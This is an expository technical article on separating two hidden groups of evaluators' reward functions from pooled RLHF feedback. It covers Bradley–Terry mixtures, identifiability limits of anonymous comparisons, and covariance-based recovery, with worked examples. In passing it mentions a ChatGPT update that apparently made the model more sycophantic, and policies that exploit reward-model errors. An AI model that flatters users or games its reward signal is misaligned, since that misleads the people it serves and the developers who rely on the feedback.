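# Separating two hidden reward functions from the mixed feedback of different evaluators

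## Two types of evaluator and one stream of feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly large language models, on people's judgements of the systems' outputs. These people, usually called evaluators or annotators, do not all want the same thing, yet most training pipelines treat their answers as if they came from one person. Researchers study this mismatch with mixture models, in which each evaluator belongs to a hidden group and the learner observes only the pooled answers. The smallest such model has two groups, each with its own reward function, a rule that scores how good each output is. The task is to recover both functions from the pooled answers.

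### How human feedback trains a model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard pipeline from a statistician's point of view. Developers start with a pretrained language model and fine-tune it on good answers written by people. Annotators then see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, which is often much easier than writing an ideal answer. The developers train a reward model on these choices, often using a copy of the language model with a new output layer that produces a single score. Finally, they adjust the language model's policy, the rule that gives each possible answer its probability, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps the new policy near the old one, because a policy that drifts too far can exploit errors in the reward model without giving better answers. Direct preference optimisation,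 a popular shortcut, fits the policy to the choices in one step, but the resulting policy still implies a reward function.

Feedback can also be a plain yes or no. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the ChatGPT model update of 25 April 2025 included a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, one of several changes that may together have made the model more sycophantic. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chat system that uses such feedback more cautiously. Its developers predict thumbs-up clicks to help rank candidate answers, but do not train the policy directly on the predictions.

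*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of a single reward function to the view that annotators are interchangeable and that conflicting answers are noisy readings of a common truth. This approach has worked well where evaluators largely agree. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the preference homogeneity assumption and adds a practical reason for using one reward function: developers often cannot see who gave which answer.

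Some models partly relax the assumption. Liu and colleagues describe a family of models in which all annotators share one reward function but differ in reliability, so a careful annotator's choices follow the shared rewards more closely than a careless one's. These models cannot represent two careful annotators who want opposite things.

### The two-type model

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of disagreement between evaluators. When a user writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss," some people prefer a reply that affirms their faith, and others prefer a secular one.

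Suppose that every evaluator belongs to one of two types and either approves a reply x or does not. A type 1 evaluator approves x with probability p1(x), and a type 2 evaluator approves it with probability p2(x). With yes/no feedback, these probabilities are the per-type rewards. A fraction w of evaluators, called the type share, belongs to type 1 and the remaining 1 − w belongs to type 2, but nobody records which type each evaluator is.

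Kwon, Caramanis and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Reward-Mixing MDPs*, analyse this model for decision problems that unfold in steps (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard formal version of such a problem). They take equal shares, w = 1/2, and work with two combinations of the per-type rewards:

p+(x) = (p1(x) + p2(x))/2

p−(x) = (p1(x) − p2(x))/2

Here p+(x) is the average of the two types' rewards, and p−(x) is half the difference, p1(x) − p2(x). The sign of p−(x) shows which type likes x more, and its size shows how far apart the types are. The per-type rewards are then p1(x) = p+(x) + p−(x) and p2(x) = p+(x) − p−(x). The average is easy to estimate, so most of the difficulty is in estimating p−.

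The numbers in this table are invented, with equal shares:

| Reply to "I'm struggling with a loss" | p1 | p2 | p+ | p− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort that draws on faith | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.30 |
| Secular comfort | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| A question about what happened | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |
| A change of subject | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

By average reward, the two comforting replies tie and the question ranks above both, although it is neither type's favourite. The ranking also depends on the mix of evaluators. If type 1 makes up 70% of them, the average reward of the faith-based reply is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.72, and it ranks above the question even though neither type's rewards have changed.

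### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

When evaluators compare answers instead of rating them, the learner needs a rule that connects choices to rewards, usually the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, an evaluator with reward function r prefers answer a to answer b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a reward difference of 1 in favor of a gives about 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

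The formula depends only on the difference between the rewards. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) remark in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that adding a constant to r therefore has no observable effect. Rewards of 2 and 1 produce the same choices as rewards of 102 and 101. Changing the unit would show in the data, because doubling every reward, for example, makes the choices more decisive.

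With two types there are two functions, r1 and r2, and a randomly drawn evaluator prefers a to b with probability

w · σ(r1(a) − r1(b)) + (1 − w) · σ(r2(a) − r2(b)).

Each reward function has its own free constant. So even perfect knowledge of each type's comparisons would show only that type 1 prefers the faith-based reply to the secular one, and by how much, not whether type 1 likes that reply more than type 2 does. Approval rates can be compared across types, at least as rates (0.90 against 0.30).

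### What the record keeps

The same evaluators giving the same answers can leave very different datasets behind, depending on what the developers store.

In single anonymous feedback, each row holds an item and an answer, and nothing marks two rows as coming from the same person. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) notes that many open preference datasets come without annotator identities. HelpSteer2 lacks them, while MultiPref includes them. Such rows reveal the average answer to each question but generally not how evaluators split to produce it. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves this for binary comparisons.

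Linked feedback adds an evaluator number to each row. The type stays hidden, but rows with the same number are known to share a type. Zhang and colleagues built their Community Alignment dataset this way, with 233,319 comparisons from annotators in five countries and many conversations per annotator. Two comparisons per person can be enough to count as linked. Shirali and colleagues study data with paired comparisons from the same person, and Saravanan and colleagues consider asking one annotator the same question twice. In the model of Kwon and colleagues, rewards are linked by episode. Each episode starts with a random choice between the two reward functions, and the chosen function generates every reward in that episode.

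When each row of feedback is labelled with the evaluator's type, the learner can separate the two reward functions by estimating each from its own type's rows. This requires someone to know the types beforehand. In an analysis of Pew opinion surveys, for example, Shirali and colleagues estimate separate rewards for Republicans, Democrats and people with neither leaning. Party is a usable label to the extent that members of a party share a reward function, but a party could also contain both types.

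### Identifiability and the label swap

A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it uniquely, so that unlimited data would reveal it. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2008) stresses that this question comes before estimation, because it concerns whether the parameters could be determined if the distribution of the observations were known exactly. Collecting more of the same data does not help if the parameters are not identifiable, and even identifiable parameters may require an impractical amount of data to estimate.

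Allman and colleagues study a family of models that includes the two-type model. Models in this family always have one ambiguity, called the label swap. In the two-type model, exchanging the names "type 1" and "type 2" and replacing w by 1 − w leaves every observable probability unchanged. This is harmless because the names carry no information, and statisticians call a model identifiable if it has no other ambiguity.

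Swapping the type labels reverses the sign of p− in every row of the table, but reversing it in only one row is a real error. If a learner gets only the sign for secular comfort wrong, it infers that type 1 approves the two comforting replies at rates of 0.90 and 0.80, and type 2 at rates of 0.30 and 0.40. All the average rewards are still correct, but the learner has found a generous group and a grudging one instead of a religious group and a secular one.

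Often a model is only generically identifiable, meaning that it is identifiable except on a set of parameter values of measure zero. For example, if the two types agreed exactly on every item, the type share would not affect the data and so could not be estimated from them. Parameters drawn at random would almost never produce such a case, and Allman and colleagues argue that generic identifiability is generally enough for data analysis. It may not be enough when the parameters are close to such a case.

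### Recovering, predicting and choosing

Recovering the reward functions is the hardest thing to do with the data, and a developer who only wants to predict feedback may not need to do it. If the answers are anonymous, the average reward is enough for the learner to predict that about 60 in 100 evaluators will approve the faith-based reply, without knowing each evaluator's type. To predict a person's second answer from the first, the learner also needs to know how the types differ.

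The developer may instead want a good policy, and then whether p+ is sufficient depends on what the policy can do. If the system must give everyone the same reply and the aim is the highest average approval, p+ is again sufficient, and the best reply is the question about what happened, with an average approval of 0.65. Suppose now that the same person sends two messages of this kind, and the system can use the first verdict to choose its second reply. Asking a question both times earns 1.30 approvals on average. Opening with the faith-based reply earns 0.60 on the first message, but an evaluator who approves it is of type 1 with probability 0.75, and one who does not is of type 2 with probability 0.875. If the system follows an approval with another faith-based reply and a disapproval with a secular one, the second reply is approved with probability 0.75 in both cases. This policy earns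 1.35 approvals on average, and the average rewards alone are not enough to find it.

Under the general test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), data are sufficient for a purpose if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also lead to the same result for that purpose. The free constant in the Bradley–Terry model is not a problem for finding one type's favourite reply, since adding the same amount to every reply's reward does not change which reply is best.

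Kwon and colleagues rely on the same distinction. In their setting, some pairs of situations can never occur in one episode, so the learner gets no linked feedback on them and may be unable to recover the reward functions. They prove that it can still find a policy with near-optimal average reward, because a model that predicts whole episodes well is good enough for choosing actions. The feedback does not settle whether the average is the right objective for people who disagree.

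### The modelling assumptions

The two-type model assumes that evaluators fall into discrete types. Zhang and colleagues give some reason to think this is an idealisation. They had 15,000 people in five countries choose among chatbot replies written to reflect different values, and scored each person on two scales, one running from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression. People differed a great deal in every country, but their scores formed a single peak around the middle. Two types that lie close together could still produce this pattern, since each person answered only 20 prompts and such scores are noisy. Still, the scores look more like a continuum, which two types can at best summarise coarsely.

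The model also assumes that rewards are stable. It allows some inconsistency, since an approval chance of 0.90 instead of 1 means that the same person may answer differently on different days. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem often goes deeper, because people answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot under the influence of the wording. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from existing feedback data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A type recovered by the two-type model is therefore a pattern of answers that may not reflect a set of values. For example, an evaluator who answers at random fits the model as a member of a type that approves everything with probability one half. Ghafouri and colleagues also describe annotators who read "helpful"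 as "informative" while others read it as "emotionally supportive", and these could also show up as two types.

The last assumption is that an evaluator's answers are independent given the type, so a type 1 evaluator approves both x and y with probability p1(x) · p1(y). Real clicks can violate this. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that users tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and goodbyes, and that reward models trained on user signals gave too much weight to the mood of earlier turns. A good mood that lasts through a conversation makes a person's answers correlated even if everyone has the same reward function. Of the three assumptions, this is probably the most dangerous one to get wrong, because linked feedback reveals the types through correlations between one person's answers, and a learner that attributes all of these correlations to type will mistake differences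 in mood for differences in values.

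## What single anonymous answers can and cannot reveal

### Yes/no ratings

When each evaluator gives a single anonymous yes or no, the chance that reply x gets a yes is

w · p1(x) + (1 − w) · p2(x),

which is the average reward of x. A yes/no answer has only two outcomes, so this one number fixes its whole distribution. The rows are independent, because each comes from a different randomly drawn person, and so the average rewards fix the distribution of the entire dataset. Two populations with the same average rewards produce the same data, however many rows the developer collects.

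In a divided population, half of the evaluators approve every reply and the other half approve none. In a uniform population, every evaluator approves each reply with probability 1/2. Each row is a fair coin toss in both cases, but the half-difference p− is 1/2 on every reply in the divided population, the largest possible value, and zero in the uniform one.

The average does limit the half-difference. With equal shares, p+(x) + p−(x) and p+(x) − p−(x) must both lie between 0 and 1, so the size of p−(x) is at most the smaller of p+(x) and 1 − p+(x). The faith-based reply in the earlier table has an average of 0.60, which allows any half-difference from −0.40 to +0.40. If 95% of evaluators approve a reply, the half-difference is at most 0.05, so two equal types cannot disagree much about it. When the shares are unknown, the types could disagree strongly even at 95% approval, since a type that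 makes up 5% of evaluators could be rejecting the reply every time. The limits apply to each reply separately, and we cannot tell from the data whether the type that prefers one reply is also the type that prefers another.

This argument holds however p1 and p2 vary from reply to reply, so it applies to any reward structure. It doesn't prevent a developer from learning the average reward. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, which is anything that affects the feedback but is missing from the learner's input, such as the evaluator's type. It shows that least-squares regression on ratings converges to the average reward even when hidden context is present, but this guarantee does not generally extend to learning from comparisons.

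### Comparisons between opposite types

According to Pukdee and colleagues, anonymous comparisons determine the probability that a random evaluator prefers one reply to another, for each pair of replies that evaluators compare. This is true whatever process produced the choices, so the evaluators need not follow the Bradley–Terry model or even have reward functions. For some populations, however, these probabilities imply almost nothing about the two hidden types.

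Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, give a short proof. They assume that an evaluator's reward for a reply is a weighted sum of the reply's features, such as relevance and style, and write β for the list of weights. Half of the evaluators have weights β and the other half have −β, so each type dislikes exactly what the other likes. Let t be the amount by which the β type's reward for reply a exceeds its reward for reply b. For the −β type the difference is −t. A random evaluator then prefers a to b with probability

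½ · σ(t) + ½ · σ(−t) = ½ · σ(t) + ½ · (1 − σ(t)) = ½,

because σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t). The difference t has dropped out, so the probability is one half for every pair and every β. Mild opposites, fierce opposites and a population of indifferent people with β = 0 all produce the same coin tosses. This ambiguity goes well beyond the label swap.

The proof works for any reward function r paired with −r, not just a weighted sum, but it requires equal shares and exact opposition. If 60% of evaluators have weights β and 40% have −β, the probability becomes 0.4 + 0.2 · σ(t), which varies with t, so the data carry some information about β. The example therefore proves only that single comparisons can fail to identify two types. The types could still be generically identifiable, and under some structural assumptions they are. Yes/no ratings are worse, because they fail to identify the types in every population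 except those in which everyone gives the same answer.

Chidambaram and colleagues also simulated the opposite-types case with three invented personalities, two of them exact opposites with a 30% share each. Each simulated evaluator made one choice between two phrases. The algorithm alternates between guessing each evaluator's type and fitting a language model to each guessed group. For the two opposed personalities, the best-matching models predicted 51.5% and 55.0% of choices correctly, barely better than guessing, compared with 65.1% for the third. Models trained with the true labels reached 76.0% and 77.3% on the opposed pair. The cancellation probably does not explain the whole gap, since the algorithm also fell well short of those figures when evaluators chose among three phrases, which in theory restores identifiability.

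### Every explanation of a split vote

Saravanan and colleagues go further than a counterexample and work out every explanation that is compatible with the answers to one comparison question. They allow for evaluators who have no strict preference. An evaluator's true response to "a or b?" is +1 for a, −1 for b, or 0 for a tie, a refusal or an inability to compare the two. The interface accepts only a or b, and an evaluator whose true response is 0 settles the matter with a fair coin. Three quantities describe the population:

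- μ, the aggregate preference, is the average response. It is +1 if everyone prefers a and −1 if everyone prefers b.
- τ, the persistent disagreement, is the variance between types. Each type has its own average response, and τ measures how widely these averages spread around μ.
- α is the share of non-binary responses, the ones equal to 0.

Inconsistency within a single type does not count towards τ. With two equally common types and no non-binary responses, τ is (p1 − p2)², where p1 and p2 are the probabilities that the first and second types choose a.

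The recorded answer is a with probability (1 + μ)/2, so the data fix μ. They do not fix τ or α. The theorem states that the compatible values are exactly those with

0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

Both upper limits have short proofs. If a type gives non-binary responses with probability s, its average response m satisfies |m| ≤ 1 − s. Averaging this inequality over the types gives the limit on α. Since m lies between −1 and 1, m² is no larger than |m|, so the average of m² is at most 1 − α. Subtracting μ² from the average of m² gives the variance τ, which yields the limit on τ. Saravanan and colleagues show that every value within the limits is possible by constructing populations that produce it. A population with a single type gives τ = 0. The upper limit on τ is reached by a population with three types: one that always prefers a, one that always prefers b and one that never has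 a preference. Mixing these two populations in different proportions produces every value in between.

If 70% of the recorded answers are a, for instance, then μ = 0.4, and all of these populations fit the data:

| Population | τ | α |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers a on 70% of occasions and b on the rest | 0 | 0 |
| 70% always prefer a and 30% always prefer b | 0.84 | 0 |
| 40% always prefer a and 60% have no preference | 0.24 | 0.60 |

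Assuming two equal types narrows the range of possible τ values but does not determine τ. If all responses are binary, τ can be anywhere from 0 to 0.36. It reaches 0.36 when one type always chooses a and the other chooses it 40% of the time.

The range is widest when the vote splits evenly, so that μ = 0. Saravanan and colleagues single out three cases that would all produce this even split. With τ = 0 and α = 0, every evaluator is equally likely to pick either reply on any occasion. With τ = 1 and α = 0, half of the evaluators always prefer a and the other half always prefer b. With τ = 0 and α = 1, nobody has a preference, and evaluators pick a reply only because they are forced to choose. A developer would want to average out the noise in the first case, offer each group its own reply in the second, and ask a better question in the third.

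No statistical test can reliably distinguish any two of these worlds using the binary answers. The answers have the same distribution in both worlds, so a test gives each result with the same probability in both. If it is right with probability q in one world, it is right with probability at most 1 − q in the other, so it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. In a simulation with 512 binary answers per question, a rule that had to choose among the three treatments performed near chance.

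The theorem assumes neither reward functions nor the Bradley–Terry model, so it applies to any reward structure. The fair coin is a generous assumption. If evaluators without a preference tend to click whichever answer comes first, the record can show a majority that nobody holds, and even μ is then in doubt. An important limitation is that the theorem treats each question separately. Its proof changes τ and α on one question and leaves behaviour on the others untouched. An assumption that ties the questions together, such as two types that each follow the Bradley–Terry model across many replies, rules out some of the populations that the theorem allows. Different data would also help, since an option to abstain reveals α directly and asking the same person twice reveals τ through the covariance of the two answers.

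### Ranking replies by average reward

A developer may not be interested in the types and may only want to rank replies by average reward. Yes/no ratings are enough for that, but comparisons in general are not, because they record which reply a person prefers and only indirectly how much.

Shirali and colleagues give an example with two replies, y1 and y2. For 90% of evaluators, y1 has reward 0.5 and y2 has reward 1. The other 10% find y2 offensive and give it −10, while y1 again gets 0.5. The average reward of y1 is 0.5 and that of y2 is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1, so y1 should rank first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, a random evaluator prefers y2 with probability

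0.9 · σ(0.5) + 0.1 · σ(−10.5) ≈ 0.56.

Now imagine a second population in which everyone's reward for y2 is about 0.24 higher than for y1. A random evaluator again prefers y2 with probability 0.56. The two populations produce the same data but require opposite rankings, so any algorithm must rank the responses wrongly for one of them, even with unlimited data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues had already proved a version of this for evaluators who always choose the reply they like better. They describe a chatbot for college applicants that could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and would slightly prefer to read something else, while the other 20% benefit from the information. The comparisons will be 80 to 20 against mentioning the grant whether the benefit is small or large. If each high-income user loses one unit of reward,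 mentioning the grant gives a higher average reward if each low-income user gains more than four units, but the comparisons don't show whether they do.

The same paper gives a condition under which comparisons do produce the average ranking. Evaluators' departures from the average reward must be independent from one reply to the next and follow the same distribution for every reply, and some further mild requirements must hold. Random slips of judgement can meet this condition, but disagreement between two types of evaluator violates it, because an evaluator's departure on one reply gives evidence of their type, and so of their departures on other replies.

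Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, extended the impossibility to the Bradley–Terry model. Their example has two equally common types of evaluator and two items, a and b. In one population, both types' rewards for b exceed those for a by 0.69. In another, one type's reward for b is 6.91 higher than its reward for a, and the other type's is 0.69 lower. A random evaluator prefers a with probability one third in both populations, but the average advantage of b is 0.69 in the first and 3.11 in the second. Increasing the 6.91 advantage widens the gap between these averages without limit and leaves the data unchanged, so every algorithm is arbitrarily far from the average reward for some population. This matters when training weighs reward against a penalty for changing the model, because the size of the advantage then affects the resulting policy.

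Item b is ahead in both of these populations because, with two equally common types under the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons reveal the order of the average rewards. Let d1 and d2 be the two types' reward differences in favour of a. A majority prefers a when σ(d1) + σ(d2) > 1, which is equivalent to σ(d1) > σ(−d2), and therefore to d1 + d2 > 0. So the majority prefers the item with the higher average reward, and a developer can recover the ranking by taking the majority on every pair, though not the distances between items. This depends on the evaluators' inconsistency, which shows how close a choice is for them. If evaluators never made errors, two equally common types with opposite preferences would split 50 to 50 however strongly each side felt, and comparisons would no longer reveal even the order.

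Shirali and colleagues nonetheless state a broader impossibility, covering any continuous preference model (one in which a small change in rewards changes the choice probabilities only slightly) with at least two replies and two types. This result depends on their definition of "learnable", which requires an algorithm to do better than chance with a number of comparisons that may depend on the average rewards but not on the per-type rewards. In one proof, they take any population, multiply everyone's rewards by a factor γ, and add indifferent people until the original evaluators make up only 1/γ of the total. The average rewards stay the same, but more of the answers become coin tosses as γ grows. If the original evaluators all share a reward difference of 1 in favour of y2, then y2 wins 73% of comparisons at first, 50.5% when γ is 100 and 50.05% when γ is 1,000. Most answers still favour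 the reply with the higher average reward, but detecting that majority takes on the order of 40,000 comparisons at γ = 100 and 4 million at γ = 1,000. This proof is therefore about limited data, and the offensive-reply example is the stronger objection because more data would not answer it.

### Low error on the pooled data

A model can predict the pooled answers well and still be badly wrong about every group that gave them. A position paper for ICML 2026, *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, measures this in simulations. Two groups with opposing preferences over five attributes follow the Bradley–Terry model, and a single reward model learns from their pooled comparisons. When the conflict is strong, the fitted weights are close to zero, so the model predicts probabilities near 50% for every pair, much as the β and −β example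 would suggest. Its mean squared error is 0.008 on the aggregate preferences and 0.06 to 0.07 within the groups. The square roots of these figures give typical errors of about 9 percentage points for the whole population and about 25 for a given group.

Another simulation varies how much the groups differ. The paper defines the masking ratio as the within-group error divided by the aggregate error. This ratio rises from 1.08 to 4.32 as the diversity setting goes from 0 to 3. These figures depend on the simulated groups and attributes, so they don't show how large the problem is in real feedback. But the ratio should generally rise as groups differ more, so low error on pooled test data is poor evidence that a reward model represents any particular group.

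The simulations do not show that the groups are impossible to recover, because a single reward function cannot fit two opposed groups even when every row carries a group label. The large within-group errors would appear whether or not the data could separate the types. The paper's general claim is that when groups conflict, pooled comparisons cannot identify both the composition of the groups and their preferences, regardless of sample size. This is correct for exact opposites in equal numbers and for any single question, but it is too strong for Bradley–Terry groups with many items. Procaccia and colleagues point out that their impossibility result, which needs only two items, does not contradict earlier work that identifies such mixtures when there are enough items.

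*Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* also asks researchers to disclose the make-up of the subgroups, the estimates within each subgroup with their uncertainty, the size of the identification gap, and how much the results depend on the mixture assumed at the outset. The last disclosure is especially useful when a Bayesian analysis reports on hidden types. Suppose a population consists of two exactly opposite types in equal numbers, and two analysts know this but not how strongly the types disagree. One starts out believing that the disagreement is mild and the other that it is strong. Under both beliefs, the two possible answers to each comparison are equally likely, so even a million comparisons leave both analysts' beliefs unchanged.

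## Recovering both reward functions from pairs of signals

With only one rating per evaluator, the divided population, in which half of the evaluators approve everything and half approve nothing, looks the same as the uniform one, in which every rating is a coin toss. But if each evaluator rates two replies, 50% of the divided population approves both, compared with 25% of the uniform one. Kwon and colleagues use this difference to recover both reward functions when the two types of evaluator are equally common.

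### Why the covariance isolates the half-difference

Suppose a randomly drawn evaluator rates replies xi and xj. Write ri and rj for the two answers, with 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval, so that the product ri · rj is 1 only if the evaluator approves both replies. The answers are independent given the type, so a type 1 evaluator approves both with probability p1(xi) · p1(xj), and a type 2 evaluator with probability p2(xi) · p2(xj). With equal shares, the expected product is

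E[ri · rj] = ½ · p1(xi) · p1(xj) + ½ · p2(xi) · p2(xj).

Now replace p1 by p+ + p− and p2 by p+ − p−. Mixed terms such as p+(xi) · p−(xj) appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. This leaves

E[ri · rj] = p+(xi) · p+(xj) + p−(xi) · p−(xj).

Subtracting the product of the averages gives the covariance of the two answers, uij:

uij = E[ri · rj] − p+(xi) · p+(xj) = p−(xi) · p−(xj).

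The learner can estimate the covariance uij by counting how many evaluators approve each reply and how many approve both. The covariance is positive when one type likes both replies more than the other type does, and negative when each type likes one of the replies more than the other type does. It is zero when the two types like at least one of the replies equally.

Here is an example with three replies:

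| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| p2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| p+ | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| p− | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

The learner can observe only the row of averages, p+. A type 1 evaluator approves both x1 and x2 with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and a type 2 evaluator does so with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so 21% of all evaluators approve both. If evaluators did not differ by type, the figure would be 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. The covariance u12 is therefore 0.21 − 0.30 = −0.09. The same calculation gives u13 = 0.39 − 0.36 = 0.03 and u23 = 0.27 − 0.30 = −0.03.

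The derivation uses only averages, so it also works for star ratings, where it recovers each type's mean rating of each reply. For ratings with a few possible values, Kwon and colleagues suggest recording how often each pair of values occurs, which would let the learner recover each type's full distribution of ratings.

### From covariances to reward functions

The covariances can be arranged in a square matrix B, with one row and one column for each reply. If the diagonal entries are p−(xi)², then B = qqᵀ, where q is the column of half-differences. Every row of B is a multiple of qᵀ, so B has rank one.

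An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that stays on the same line when the matrix multiplies it, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which its length changes. Multiplying B by q gives q times the sum of the squared half-differences, so q is an eigenvector with that sum as its eigenvalue λ. All other eigenvalues are zero. Software usually returns eigenvectors of length one, so the learner multiplies the leading eigenvector by √λ to restore the length of q.

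In the example, λ = 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.19 and the leading eigenvector is about (0.69, −0.69, 0.23). Multiplying the eigenvector by √0.19 ≈ 0.436 gives the half-differences (0.3, −0.3, 0.1). Adding these to the averages gives type 1's rewards, (0.9, 0.2, 0.7), and subtracting them gives type 2's, (0.3, 0.8, 0.5).

*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) applies the same algebra to a different problem, in which several classifiers answer the same yes/no questions and nobody knows the correct answers. The correct answer corresponds to the evaluator's type, and each classifier corresponds to a reply. The covariance between two classifiers is proportional to the product of how far each one's accuracy is above chance, so the leading eigenvector ranks the classifiers. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled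 Data* (2014) computes each classifier's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is yes and those whose correct answer is no. When the two kinds of question are equally common, its formulas reduce to the same adding and subtracting.

### The missing diagonal

Ordinary ratings do not supply the diagonal entries p−(xi)². An answer of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so multiplying each answer by itself, averaging, and subtracting the squared average gives the variance p+(xi) · (1 − p+(xi)), which contains no information about the types. For classifiers, Parisi and colleagues prove the equivalent result that only the off-diagonal covariances follow the rank-one pattern.

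A learner that put the variances on the diagonal anyway would get wrong answers, no matter how much data it collected. In the example, the diagonal would be (0.24, 0.25, 0.24) instead of (0.09, 0.09, 0.01), and the scaled eigenvector would be about (0.38, −0.40, 0.21). The types would seem further apart on every reply than they really are, and about twice as far apart on x3.

With three replies, the learner can do without the diagonal. The product u12 · u13 contains p−(x1) twice and each of the other half-differences once, and dividing by u23 removes those two. Therefore

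|p−(x1)| = √|u12 · u13 / u23|.

In the example, this is √(0.09 × 0.03 / 0.03) = 0.3. Swapping the roles of the replies gives 0.3 for x2 and √(0.03 × 0.03 / 0.09) = 0.1 for x3.

The formula fails if u23 is zero, and it is sensitive to errors when u23 is small. If sampling error changed u23 from −0.03 to −0.02, the estimate for x1 would rise from 0.30 to 0.37.

With many replies, different triples give slightly different estimates of the same half-difference. Logarithms offer a way to use all the pairs at once, since they turn each product into a sum:

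log|uij| = log|p−(xi)| + log|p−(xj)|.

Parisi and colleagues find the values that best fit all these equations, use them to fill in the diagonal, and then compute the eigenvector. Some covariances are better measured than others, so Kwon and colleagues compute a confidence interval for each pair and use a linear program (an optimisation problem with linear constraints) to find half-differences that fit all the intervals. Where the data allow a range of half-differences, the program tends to select small ones. The algorithm then shrinks any half-difference that would put an approval rate below 0 or above 1.

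### Making the signs consistent

The three-item formula gives the sizes of the half-differences, and the signs of the covariances show how their signs relate. If we take p−(x1) to be positive, then p−(x2) must be negative because u12 is negative, and p−(x3) must be positive because u13 is positive. The remaining covariance, u23, is negative, as it should be when p−(x2) and p−(x3) have opposite signs.

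This check can show that the model is wrong. The product u12 · u13 · u23 is the square of the product of the three half-differences, so it cannot be negative. If a large dataset showed clearly negative covariances for all three pairs, two types with independent answers could not have produced it.

With limited data, the estimate of a covariance close to zero may have the wrong sign. Kwon and colleagues therefore ignore the sign of any pair whose confidence interval includes zero. Finding signs that satisfy the remaining pairs is a 2-satisfiability problem, a kind of logic problem that computers can solve quickly.

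If we had started by taking p−(x1) to be negative, all the signs would have been reversed, giving (−0.3, 0.3, −0.1), but this only swaps the labels and is harmless. For Parisi and colleagues, reversing every sign is a real error because it turns good classifiers into bad ones, so they rule it out by assuming that most classifiers do better than chance. With evaluator types, we don't need that assumption when the shares are equal, but we need extra information when they differ.

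### Too few replies or too few pairs

Suppose evaluators rate only x1 and x2. The learner can find the averages, 0.6 and 0.5, and the covariance, −0.09. These three numbers fix how often each combination of two answers occurs, so there is nothing else to learn from the data. But there are four unknown approval rates, and many populations fit:

| p−(x1) | p−(x2) | Type 1 approves x1, x2 | Type 2 approves x1, x2 |
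|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.90, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.80 |
| 0.40 | −0.225 | 1.00, 0.275 | 0.20, 0.725 |
| 0.18 | −0.50 | 0.78, 0.00 | 0.42, 1.00 |

The learner can infer that the type with the higher reward for x1 has the lower reward for x2, and it can correctly predict an evaluator's second answer from the first. But it cannot determine how much reward either type assigns to either reply.

Adding replies on which the types agree does not help. The four replies to "I'm struggling with a loss" have half-differences of +0.30, −0.20, 0 and 0, so their only non-zero covariance is −0.06. Even if millions of evaluators each rated all four replies once, the learner could not recover the two reward functions. A generically identifiable model can have exceptional cases like this one. Adding one more reply on which the types disagree would make recovery possible.

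When evaluators rate only some of the replies, recovery also depends on which pairs they rate. In a graph whose points are the replies, a line joins two replies if the learner knows their covariance. If the example had only the lines from x1 to x2 and from x2 to x3, multiplying p−(x2) by 1.5 and dividing the other two half-differences by 1.5 would give (0.2, −0.45, 0.067) without changing either known product.

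This rescaling is possible whenever the replies can be split into two groups so that every line joins one group to the other. Such a graph is called bipartite. Four replies joined in a square form a bipartite graph, so their four covariances do not determine their four half-differences. A loop with an odd number of replies, such as a triangle, prevents the rescaling. We would have to alternate between multiplying and dividing around the loop, so two neighbours would both be multiplied or both be divided, which would change their product.

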